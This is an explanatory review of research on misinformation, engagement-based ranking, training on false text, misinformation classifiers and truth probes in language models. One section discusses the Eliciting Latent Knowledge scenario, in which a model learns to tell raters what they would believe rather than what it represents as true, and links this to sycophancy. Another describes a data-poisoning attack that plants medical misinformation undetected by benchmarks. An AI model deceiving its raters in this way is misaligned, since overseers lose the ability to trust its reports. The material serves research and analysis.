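In *Ranking for engagement* (2026), Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio attribute the problem to which users react. The unknown fact in their model is a number, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Users' prior views and the available news items each form a bell curve around the true value. Before clicking, users can see only which side of a middle position an item is on, and most prefer items on their own side. Users are also more likely to click on items near the top of the page.

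After reading an item, a user may "highlight" it, which covers liking and sharing. Only active users do this, and only if the item lies within half a standard deviation of their own view. The probability that a user is active rises with the user's distance from the middle. In the simplest version of the formula, it is

P(active) = 1 − e^(−d²/2)

where d is that distance in standard deviations. This gives 0% for someone exactly in the middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. The platform then ranks items by popularity, counting each click as 1 and each highlight as an additional η. When the middle position coincides with the truth, the clicks on items at position y are approximately proportional to

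(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

Here f(y) is the supply of items at that position, and μ(y) is the chance that a click leads to a highlight.

An item at the truth is within reach of 38% of users, but these users rarely highlight anything, so μ is only about 1.5% if we ignore users' preference for their own side. An item 1.5 standard deviations away is within reach of only 14% of users, but many of them are active, so μ is about 8%. With η = 0, this difference in μ has no effect, and clicks cluster around the truth. With η = 100, the distant item gets 3.7 times as many clicks as it would if both items had the same chance of a highlight. In Germano and colleagues' simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the clicked items from 2.4 to 3.6. It also increased engagement, which gives a platform a reason to choose a high η. They call the effect "crowding out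 the truth", and it can occur even when authors are honest and the platform doesn't want to mislead anyone.

The result reverses if extreme users are no more active than anyone else. The item at the truth then has the advantage, because 38% of users are close enough to highlight it and only 14% are close enough to highlight the other item. Raising η to 100 then reduced the average distance from 2.4 to 1.7. Highlights work like votes in this version, and people's votes are good evidence when their errors cancel out. Germano and colleagues think this version describes product reviews and early practical advice about COVID-19 better than it describes politics. They cite data from over 10 million Facebook users, in which shares of political news were concentrated at the ideological extremes while shares of sports and entertainment were not.

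"Misinformation" in this model means distance from the truth, so an item can count as misinformation without containing a false sentence. The main result also depends on the truth being in the middle of public opinion. This is a strong assumption, since people at an extreme are sometimes right, and most people are far from the truth when a misconception is popular. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change when the true value is far from the middle position. The model's conclusions therefore apply to topics on which people are right on average and the most active users are not typical. On those topics, a platform could reduce the harm by giving highlights less weight or by changing whose highlights count, as bridging-based ranking does by favoring items approved by people who usually disagree.

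### Predicting the rater or reporting the truth

Approval of a chatbot's answers seems to be a better signal, because a developer can ask raters to choose the more accurate of two answers. But their choice does not label either answer as true, and adding the same number to every answer's reward would leave the predicted choices unchanged. Careful raters who check sources would reduce this problem considerably. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, has argued that another problem would remain.

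Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and places a picture of it in front of the lens. The system has modeled these events, so its internal state represents the diamond as gone. When people ask whether the diamond is still there, training could have led the system to answer in either of two ways. It might honestly report what it represents as true and answer "no", or it might predict what a person looking at the camera image would believe and answer "yes".

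Reporting the truth and predicting the raters' judgments give the same answers on every question that the raters judge correctly, so rewards on those questions cannot favor either strategy. Mistakes that raters share favor predicting their judgments. Suppose that raters judge 1,000 training questions and get 50 wrong because of a shared misconception. A model that reports the truth earns the reward on 950 questions, while one that predicts the raters can earn it on all 1,000. If the 50 mistakes were random slips instead, neither model could predict them, and both would earn the reward on about 950.

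With perfect raters, the two strategies score equally well, so the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. Pretraining has already taught a language model a lot about what people tend to say, which should help it predict raters. But predicting a rater's belief may require a model of both the facts and what the rater has seen and understood, so reporting the facts directly could be simpler. Christiano and colleagues considered several training methods meant to favor direct reporting and described a conceivable way for each to fail. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they were not predicting that ordinary training would fail in these ways.

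A model that predicts what its raters will approve of will look truthful on any question the raters can answer correctly. To detect this strategy, an evaluator needs questions that typical raters get wrong but the evaluator can answer. Varying who asks also helps, because when the user supplies the approval, such a model predicts what that particular user wants to hear, which is sycophancy. Experiments that train models on approval are needed to measure how often real models learn to do this.

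### Would long-run satisfaction repair the proxy?

Companies can object that they don't have to optimize for the next click or thumbs-up. False information should eventually disappoint people, so a system that aims for long-run satisfaction or retention (whether users keep coming back) might learn to favor the truth.

In the model of impulses and considered preferences, retention is a better signal than visit length because users decide whether to come back based on their considered preferences. A platform that tracked retention would never go as far as 96% in the example. But the user still comes back when the value of a visit has fallen from 19 units to 1, so retention reveals little of the decline until most of the value is gone. Asking users whether they were glad they spent the time could reveal it earlier.

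Optimizing for retention favors truth only if users also find out that they were misled. Suppose that an exciting falsehood makes a user 0.5 percentage points more likely to return the next day, and that discovering it makes them 5 points less likely to return. If 5% of users discover it, the expected loss is 0.25 points, and the platform still gains from showing the falsehood. The platform breaks even at a discovery rate of 10%. The rate for bad restaurant tips is probably higher than that, because people eat the meal. It is probably no higher than 10% for false rumors about a foreign politician, and someone who follows bad dietary advice may never connect it with an illness twenty years later.

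Even users who leave because of a falsehood rarely tell the platform which post was responsible. If 80% of users return each month, an experiment needs about 2.5 million people in each group to reliably detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in that rate. A large platform can run such an experiment to compare two ranking formulas, but not to judge each of the millions of claims people post every day. To learn about individual posts, it would again have to rely on proxies, in this case quicker signals that predict retention.

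Satisfied users can also make things worse for others. In Germano and colleagues' model, the active minority gets content it likes, while everyone else sees a page that is further from the truth. A community that shares a misconception may also stay satisfied indefinitely, since its members keep confirming one another's beliefs.

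## Training experiments with known mixtures of true and false text

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of false text write the training corpus themselves. They then know which statements are true, how often each one appears and what form the errors take, and they can vary one of these while holding the others fixed. However, these experiments are less realistic. Most of the models are tiny because training from scratch is expensive, and a corpus whose errors are known exactly usually has to cover a simple subject, such as school mathematics.

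### Every problem solved twice

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a 2026 preprint by Konstantin Krestnikov, reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions in English. In his main corpus, each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and the wording of the problem doesn't indicate which will follow.

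In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution contains its own random error, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, so they are consistent with one another. True and false solutions are equally common in both versions, so a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would assign half of its probability to true solutions and half to false ones.

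Researchers usually test such models by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong answer. This overstates any preference for the truth, because the model divides its probability for wrong answers among many possible errors. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but it cannot predict which of ten possible errors will appear. It gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each error. The correct answer then wins every comparison, with 50/55, or 91%, of the pair's combined probability, even though the model gives wrong answers the same total probability as the correct one.

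Krestnikov corrects for this by adding up every wrong answer that his error generator could have written:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error n))

In the example, this gives 50 / (50 + 10 × 5) = 50%. A model that only copies frequencies scores 50% no matter how many errors are possible, so a score clearly above 50% indicates a preference for the correct answer. The method works only where someone can list all the possible errors, which is one reason to use mathematics. The main corpus had about 12 possible errors per problem.

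### Scattered errors and consistent rules

The table compares the measures for models of four sizes. Parameters are the internal weights that training adjusts, and M stands for million.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: share against all possible errors | One false rule: share of the correct solution |
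|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5M | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12M | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26M | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86M | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59.0% of the probability when compared with random errors, 9 points more than a model that only copied its training data would give it. The advantage was 28 and 37 points on the two single-error measures. On a second corpus, made with a different generator, the correct solution received 59.4%. Models of this size do prefer correct solutions, but much less strongly than the usual test suggests.

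The low scores of the smaller models are not clear evidence of a preference for errors, because small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred in their training text. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the correct answer should have received 100% of the probability. It received 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. On the second corpus, the preference for correct solutions was already visible at 12 million parameters.

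When the false text followed a consistent rule, the models showed no preference for the truth at any size, but they didn't favor the falsehood either. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among problems where both solutions had the same length, the correct solution's share was 49.3% at 86 million parameters. This fits the identification argument, because when a false rule is as regular as the true one, the model has little besides how often each appears to tell them apart.

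The model then usually prefers the more common solution. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% of pairs when the false rule supplied 70% of the solutions, and to 90% when it supplied 80%. Each problem has only one false answer here, so splitting probability among several false answers cannot distort these figures. A model that copied frequencies perfectly would prefer the more common solution in every pair, so the 72% may show only that a tiny model copies them imprecisely.

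Random errors do less damage than consistent ones, even when they outnumber correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 20% of its probability. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36% and ranked it above a given error in 76% of pairs. Consistent errors at the same ratio were ranked above the correct solution in 90% of pairs, though this test used only the smallest model.

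The difference also appears when the models write out their own solutions, choosing the most probable next character at each step. The largest model solved 52.8% of 500 test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule, although half of the solutions in each corpus were wrong. Part of this gap probably comes from the same splitting of probability that distorts the usual test. If the probability of error is split among several wrong answers, the correct answer can be the most probable one even when the model gives it no extra weight. This makes preferences harder to measure, but it helps users of a system that always gives its most probable answer.

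Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In the consistent version of the false text, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version in only 46–49% of pairs. He draws no conclusion from the version with random substitutions, because so many false paragraphs were possible that a model that only copied its training text would prefer the true version in nearly every pair.

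### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, used multiplication errors that varied between problems but that a model could predict by learning a fixed table of ten offsets. Each wrong answer was the right answer plus an offset, which depended on the last digit of one of the numbers being multiplied. For example, if the table listed +7 for the digit 3, the answer given for 23 × 4 would be 99 instead of 92.

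| How the corpus chose its wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one rule for every problem | 49.3–50.7% |
| By one digit, which the models could learn | 43.1–44.7% |
| By two or three digits, which they partly learned | 47.6–49.2% |
| By all the numbers, in a way they never learned | 53.2–56.1% |

The correct answer's share of the probability fell as the errors became easier to predict. A share below 50% could mean that the models had moved toward the false system, or that they were less sure of the arithmetic and so spread probability over wrong answers. The data Krestnikov saved are not enough to tell which. Compared only with the error used in the corpus, the correct answer still held about 65% of the probability.

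These results would matter for cleaning training data, because a filter that relies on disagreement between sources can catch scattered mistakes but not a false theory that a community repeats consistently.

Krestnikov's results call for caution because they come from a single-author preprint and from models far smaller than those in commercial use, about which he makes no claims. He has also withdrawn three claims from his first version: that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that consistent errors score below chance, and that the effect appears in models of every size. His main evidence for the first claim was that correct solutions won 47% of pairs against one false rule but 79% when the corpus switched randomly between two false rules. On the corrected measure, the share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, so splitting caused the jump. To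 his credit, he reports this openly and has published his code and the results of individual runs.

In an exception to the general pattern, correct solutions were more probable than solutions following a single false rule that changed only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct. The correct solutions' share of the probability was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. In another variant, he built checks from other areas of mathematics into the problems, and correct solutions then beat a consistent false rule in 60–71% of pairs. He has only the older pairwise measure for this variant, but the result suggests that a false theory may be easier to reject when the text also contains facts that contradict it.

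### Signs of who is writing

The problems in these corpora contain no clues about which solution will follow, whereas real text often contains clues about the writer that help predict what comes next. The persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues depends on models picking up such clues.

Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness on others from 32% to 58%. Fine-tuning it on false answers instead lowered its truthfulness to 7%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia lowered the score to 15%, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain from true answers.

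In a second test, on 83 misconceptions from a different benchmark, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59% after training on true answers. That is well within the margin of error of about 10 points, so the improvement may not have carried over to questions from another source. The effect of training on false answers clearly did, with the share falling to 31%. These results support the idea that models can learn a general habit of giving false answers, but they also suggest that some of the improvement on TruthfulQA came from patterns peculiar to that test.

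Style may matter even when a model has no other information about the writer. *Formality is favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied what models learn from conflicting statements. According to Krestnikov's summary, the models follow formality and surface quality. This tendency should help if formal pages are more accurate on average than casual ones, but it would also favor a false claim written like a journal article over a correct one in a hasty forum post.

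### Small amounts of medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical errors but scored as well as uncorrupted models on standard medical benchmarks.

Such a small share can matter because a model learns about a topic mostly from the text on that topic. Suppose 20,000 documents in a corpus of a billion discuss a particular drug accurately. Another 10,000 documents with false claims about the drug would make up only 0.001% of the corpus, but a third of its documents about the drug. The overall proportion of false text is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will be wrong about any one topic. A deliberate attack is also a more severe case than ordinary users' mistakes,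 which are usually more scattered, because an attacker can concentrate false text on a few topics and keep it consistent.

### What is true and what sounds true

Experiments with fixed mixtures usually use small models and show the result at the end of training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead followed large models during training. They used OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, whose developers have released their training data and many checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

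One test gives the model a list of labeled claims that are obviously true or obviously false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). The model then judges less obvious claims. Some are surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and others are common misconceptions. Obvious truths also sound true, so the model could learn from the labels either to pick out true claims or to pick out claims that sound true. Its answers to the less obvious claims show which it learned.

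Wen and colleagues found that the models switched back and forth between checkpoints, sometimes judging the hard claims by whether they were true and sometimes by whether they sounded true. More pretraining did not steadily improve the models' ability to judge by truth, even though their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

A related test shows how sudden the switches can be. The examples were additions and subtractions whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model then had to solve a problem whose answer broke the sequence. OLMo3's 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of these problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. One more training step barely changed the model's answers, so the switches are not just random variation between consecutive updates. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced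 the switching but did not eliminate it.

Larger models followed the shallow pattern less often. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and deeper ways of solving a task compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text it has most recently trained on determines which one it uses. In a preliminary trial on the arithmetic test, they could keep the 32-billion-parameter model on either behavior by choosing what it trained on next. They did not try this for truth. They also did not control how much of the training text was false, so the study cannot show that false text causes the switching. It does show that testing a single checkpoint can be misleading about what a model has learned. A model that fails the Mercury question may have learned the fact but be relying on plausibility at that point in training.

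### Training on popular posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) chose text by popularity, whereas the researchers in the experiments above chose it by whether it was true. They drew two sets from a million public Twitter posts. The "junk" set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, and the control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with no reactions. They continued pretraining four existing models on about 1.2 million tokens from either set or a mixture of the two, then gave every model the same short instruction training.

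The headline result comes from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from school science. The model had to reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy was 72.1% after training on the control posts and 57.2% after training on the junk. Mixtures fell in between, with 69.3% for half junk and 64.1% for four-fifths. Later comparisons with other kinds of text put this drop in context:

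| Text used for further pretraining | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| Long posts with no reactions | 72.1% |
| Randomly chosen posts | 66.8% |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6% |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2% |

Training on ordinary web pages also produced more than half of the 20-point drop from the original model's score, so much of the damage may come from further training of this kind on almost any text. Training on the popular posts still gave the worst score. The drops were smaller for the other models. Qwen3 4B, for example, scored 90.3% after the control posts and 86.4% after the junk posts.

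The popular posts were also short, so the main comparison cannot separate the effects of popularity and length. Xing and colleagues therefore also chose posts by each factor alone. The gap between the two sets was 10.0 points when they chose by length and 16.6 when they chose by popularity. Popularity seems to have its own effect on this test, while length mattered more on a test of finding information in long documents.

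The study measured reasoning and several other abilities, but not truthfulness. It did not check whether the popular posts were less accurate than the others, or whether the models repeated false claims from them. The models' mistakes also suggest that false beliefs were not the main problem. According to an automated classification, the model trained on junk skipped its reasoning in 75% of its wrong answers, and only 12% contained a factual error. A model that reads thousands of short, punchy posts may learn to reply in the same way. Later training did not fully undo the habit. Even after 50,000 instruction examples, the model scored 17 points below its original score.

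Xing and colleagues also tried a definition of junk that comes closer to misinformation. They used a language model to pick out posts that were sensational, superficial, misleading or full of conspiracy theories. Training on these posts lowered Llama's score from 76.6% to 67.7%, but the drop disappeared when a fifth of the text came from better posts. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of misinformation, because the category includes clickbait and boasts about holidays as well as false claims.

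The result still matters to developers who select training text by popularity, but it is not evidence against every such filter. A threshold of 500 reactions selects roughly the top 3% of posts, and the models learn from the posts themselves. GPT-2's three-karma rule was far less selective, and most of the pages it let through were much longer than a tweet.

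## Tests of classifiers built to detect false posts

Developers train misinformation classifiers on posts that someone has already labeled true or false, while pretraining uses no such labels. Many published classifiers score around 90% on standard tests. Researchers who reran those tests under stricter conditions found that much of this accuracy came from cues other than the truth of the posts.

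### How developers build and test a classifier

The developer first collects posts and labels each one, usually with a fact-checker's verdict or a rating of the post's source. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) distinguish expert labels for single claims, whole articles and publishers.

Most labels in Twitter15 and Twitter16, two widely used collections of tweets, come from fact-checkers' rulings on claims. The makers picked claims that a site such as Snopes had ruled on, searched Twitter for each claim's keywords and labeled the tweets they found with the site's ruling. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, found a tweet in Twitter15 that linked to an authentic Reuters photo related to flight MH17. The tweet was labeled "false" because Snopes had exposed a fabricated image connected with the same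 flight.

The developer then converts each post into features, the numbers that the classifier receives. A text classifier receives features of the wording, while a propagation classifier also receives a record of who shared the post and how it spread. Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. The developer then measures the classifier's accuracy on posts held out of training, often a random fifth of the collection. This test is fair only if the posts the classifier will be used on resemble the training posts as closely as the held-out posts do.

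### Why wording cannot settle truth

"Saturday's warehouse fire killed three people" and "Saturday's warehouse fire killed thirteen people" have the same tone, grammar and topic, so a classifier that relies on these features will give both the same label, even if one is true and the other false. "The capital of Greece is Athens" and "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki" are easier to tell apart, because a classifier built on a pretrained language model may have learned the answer. It would then be relying on facts from pretraining rather than on wording, and its pretraining data would not include last Saturday's fire.

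Text classifiers can score well if false posts in the dataset happen to sound different from true ones. Researchers call a cue a shortcut when it predicts the labels in one dataset but has no reliable connection with truth. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how readily classifiers learn shortcuts. They had a language model rewrite posts from 16 datasets so that a feature such as tone correlated with the label in the training posts. For example, the false posts might be formal and the true ones informal. They reversed the pairing in the test posts.

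| Classifier | Original posts | Sentiment reversed | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the labels | 78.1% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| DeBERTa, trained on the labels | 80.2% | 19.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Mistral, prompted without training | 53.9% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3, prompted without training | 58.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 56.9% |

BERT and DeBERTa are small language models that developers often adapt for classification. Guessing would have scored far above 7%, so these classifiers had learned the style and were applying it consistently. The test is deliberately extreme, since style and truth are rarely so closely linked in real posts. When Wan and colleagues reversed pairings by selecting existing posts instead of rewriting them, the results varied. Reversing sentiment cut DeBERTa's accuracy on Twitter16 from 75% to 25% but made no difference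 on one collection of news articles.

Rewriting all the posts to remove the shortcut, both before training and before testing, raised DeBERTa's accuracy when tone was reversed from 6.7% to as much as 52.5%. This is still far below the original 80.2%.

### New topics, publishers and dates

Verhoeven and colleagues tested how well a classifier handles changes it would meet in ordinary use. They collected 4.2 million news articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022, and labeled each article by its publisher's reliability. They then trained DeBERTa on some kinds of article and tested it on others. They scored it by the correlation between its predictions and the labels, where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect classifier.

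| What was new in the test articles | Score on familiar kinds of article | Score on the new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| An event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers, after training on center and right | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers, after training on center and left | 0.56 | 0.19 |

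The classifier performed well on coverage of the pandemic, apparently because established publishers wrote about it much as they had written about everything else. The labels describe publishers, so the classifier may have done well only by recognizing the outlets' styles. Its performance dropped most on outlets with unfamiliar political leanings, which suggests that it had partly learned how unreliable outlets on one side write.

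Social media posts are shorter and often concern a single event, so their date can matter more. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) compared the usual random split with a chronological one, which trains the classifier on earlier posts and tests it on later ones. BERT's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 87.9 to about 53 on Twitter15 and from 91.5 to 47.2 on Twitter16. With two categories of equal size, random guessing scores about 50. The drop was much smaller on PHEME, a larger collection of tweets about breaking news (84.8 to about 75), and on posts from the Chinese network Weibo (91.2 to 87.5).

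Near-copies of training posts were part of the problem with splitting Twitter15 at random. Of the 149 test posts, 35 were almost identical to a training post, and BERT classified all 35 correctly. But it also classified 102 of the other 114 correctly, so removing the near-copies would not have been enough. A classifier that has learned the label for an event can apply it to every post about that event, even if the posts share no sentences.

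### Large language models without outside evidence

A developer can avoid these training shortcuts by asking a large language model whether a post is true. The prompted models were stable in the reversed-style test, but they were hardly better than guessing even before the styles were reversed. On Verhoeven and colleagues' articles, a prompted Llama 3 scored 0.25, below the trained classifier's 0.33 on unfamiliar years. Both studies used small models that are now old.

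DeVerna and Yan (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 more recent models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on over 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had ruled on. Models without outside evidence performed poorly, even though PolitiFact's rulings are public and some may have been in the training text. Letting these models reason before answering helped very little. According to the survey of earlier work in *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026), small changes to a prompt can also cause large swings in accuracy on the same claims.

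Newer models probably contain more factual knowledge, which should help with old claims and with misconceptions that have been corrected many times. It helps much less with claims about events after training, which are the ones a platform most needs to check. Checking claims against retrieved evidence addresses this, but the system then relies on more than the text of the post.

### Reading the sharing tree

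Propagation classifiers are the most direct attempt to learn truth from engagement signals. They rely on evidence that true and false stories spread differently, and their developers hope the pattern holds across topics and languages. The input is usually a tree with the original post at the root. Each repost or reply is a node, connected to the post it responds to. Developers can add the time of each reaction and details of each user, such as account age, followers and past activity.

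Bian, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks*, describe a well-known example called Bi-GCN. Each node begins as a list of numbers based on the words in the post. The network then updates all the nodes together:

H_new = σ(Â H W)

H holds the numbers for every node, Â mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbors, W contains the weights that training adjusts, and σ replaces negative results with zero. After two such steps, a node's numbers also reflect posts two links away. One copy of the network passes information down from the original post, and another passes it up from the replies. The classifier averages the results over the tree and assigns one of four labels: true rumor, false rumor, unverified rumor or non-rumor.

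Bi-GCN correctly classified 88.6% of posts in Twitter15 and 88.0% in Twitter16, where guessing would score about 25%, and 96.1% of Weibo posts, which have only two labels. It takes replies as input, so some of its accuracy could come from users who point out that a claim is false. *Rumor Detection on Twitter with Claim-Guided Hierarchical Graph Attention Networks* (2021) describes a similar model that, in one example, gave the most weight to tweets contradicting a false rumor. Learning from such replies would be legitimate as long as the people replying are right.

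Other systems rely more on who reacts. Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*, combined each story's sharing tree with users' profiles, activity and follower links, using stories that fact-checkers had judged individually. Given a random true story and a random false one, their model ranks the two correctly 92.7% of the time. Tacchini, Ballarin and colleagues (2017), in *Some Like it Hoax*, used only the list of users who had liked each of 15,500 Facebook posts. They identified hoaxes with over 99% accuracy, even when they trained on less than 1% of the posts.

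### What the propagation classifiers had learned

Wu and Hooi tested eight existing models, four of them propagation classifiers, on events that were absent from the training data.

| Collection | Accuracy with the same events in training and test | Accuracy on new events |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

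Bi-GCN was the most accurate of the eight on new events, at 42.8% on Twitter15 and 44.3% on Twitter16, about half its headline accuracy. The largest event in Twitter15, 80 tweets about the death of the actor Paul Walker, shows why. All 80 are labeled "true", and 78 contain his name. A random split puts some of these tweets in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can get the test tweets right by learning that "paul walker" means "true".

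The reaction data contained a shortcut too, because a tweet's pattern of spread mostly revealed which older collection it came from. Twitter15 and Twitter16 merged tweets from several such collections to balance the four labels, and each collection had its own typical pattern. All the tweets from one of them were true, spread quickly and drew relatively few reactions. Wu and Hooi trained a simple classifier on two numbers, the count of reactions and the time they spanned. On new events, it scored 44.2% on Twitter15 and 55.6% on Twitter16, better than all eight existing models. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, it scored 26.9%, close to guessing.

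Likes can similarly reveal a post's origin. Verhoeven and colleagues list Tacchini and colleagues' data among the collections labeled by publisher. If every post from a page has the same label, a classifier can label posts correctly just by recognizing the page's fans. Tacchini and colleagues report that their method still worked when they kept only users who had liked both hoaxes and other posts, so it did not depend on users who liked only hoaxes. However, it could still have recognized the page, because users who liked both kinds of post may favor one.

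Monti and colleagues' labels are better, since fact-checkers had ruled on each story. But they found that people who shared true stories and people who shared false ones formed two distinct communities. They split their data by story, not by user, so the test could include users from the training data. The model also performed well when they trained it on stories from one period and tested it on stories from another, so it had learned more than the events of one moment. It may have learned which community was sharing a story, which would still help in a different period because communities change more slowly than the news.

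*Graph-based Modeling of Online Communities for Fake News Detection* (2020) tested a similar concern by removing the most active sharers from GossipCop, a collection of celebrity stories. The model's accuracy fell as more sharers were removed, but it still beat text classifiers until the sharing data became very sparse. The model therefore relied partly, but not entirely, on individual users.

In some collections, the structure of the propagation tree adds little to accuracy. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (Karn and Jensen, 2025) compared five networks that use the tree's connections with a simple one that only averages the features of its nodes. On GossipCop, the best of the five scored 96.1%, while the simple one scored 90.8% according to the paper's results table and 93.9% according to its text. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the connections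 were randomly rewired. Over three-quarters of the nodes in GossipCop and its companion collection, PolitiFact, are one step from the root, so the trees have little structure to use. On artificial data where the structure did carry information, the five networks did much better than the simple one. The result therefore points to a weakness in the collections and does not show that spread is uninformative. Developers still use these collections, as in *Propagation Structure-Semantic Transfer Learning for Robust Fake News Detection* (2026).

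### Shortcuts as evidence, and use for triage

A shortcut can still be useful, because an outlet or account that has often published false stories is more likely than others to publish another. Wu and Hooi's remedy was to pool each account's posts and learn its style and record. On new events, this raised accuracy over the best existing model by 19 percentage points on Twitter15 and 21 on Twitter16. But such a classifier estimates reputation, so it will tend to miss false claims from trusted accounts and flag true ones from distrusted accounts. A classifier that has learned a community's habits can make the same mistake about everything the community shares.

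A mediocre classifier may be acceptable if people make the final decision. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification*, describe helping human moderators as an intended use of these models. Suppose that 1% of a million daily posts are false and that staff can check 1,000 posts. If they choose at random, they will find about 10 false ones. A classifier that flags 60% of false posts and 10% of true ones would flag 6,000 false and 99,000 true posts. If staff choose at random from the flagged posts instead, they will find about 57 false ones. The same classifier would be unsuitable for automatic removal, because 94% of the posts it flags are true.

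The benchmark tests do not show whether classifiers in use on platforms would do this well. Many of the collections contain roughly equal numbers of true and false posts, and consist largely of claims that had already attracted fact-checkers' attention. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on misinformation detection, finds that the tasks researchers study often differ greatly from those platforms face. It cites Twitter's former head of trust and safety, who said in October 2023 that no automated solution yet worked in general.

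Testing whether a classifier helps staff choose which posts to check first would require a stream of new posts with a realistic share of falsehoods. The test would compare how many false posts staff find per hour with the classifier's queue and with a simpler one, such as the most widely seen posts first. Staff would also need to check a random sample of unflagged posts. If they check only flagged posts and their rulings become the classifier's next training labels, they will keep finding falsehoods in the communities it already flags most often and will never learn what it misses elsewhere.

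## Measurements inside language models: do they represent truth?

When a language model writes a falsehood, it may have learned the claim as true, or it may represent the claim as false and write it anyway because people often write it. The output looks the same in both cases, so researchers try to tell them apart by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

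### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts whether a statement is true. To train one, a researcher runs hundreds of labeled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", through a finished model whose weights stay fixed. The model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Researchers usually record the list at the last token, because only that position can carry information from the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard formula for a linear probe:

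p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

h is the list of activations (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B), μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and w holds one weight for each number. Training adjusts w until the outputs match the labels. A weighted sum of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and −2 gives 12%. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far each statement lies along that direction.

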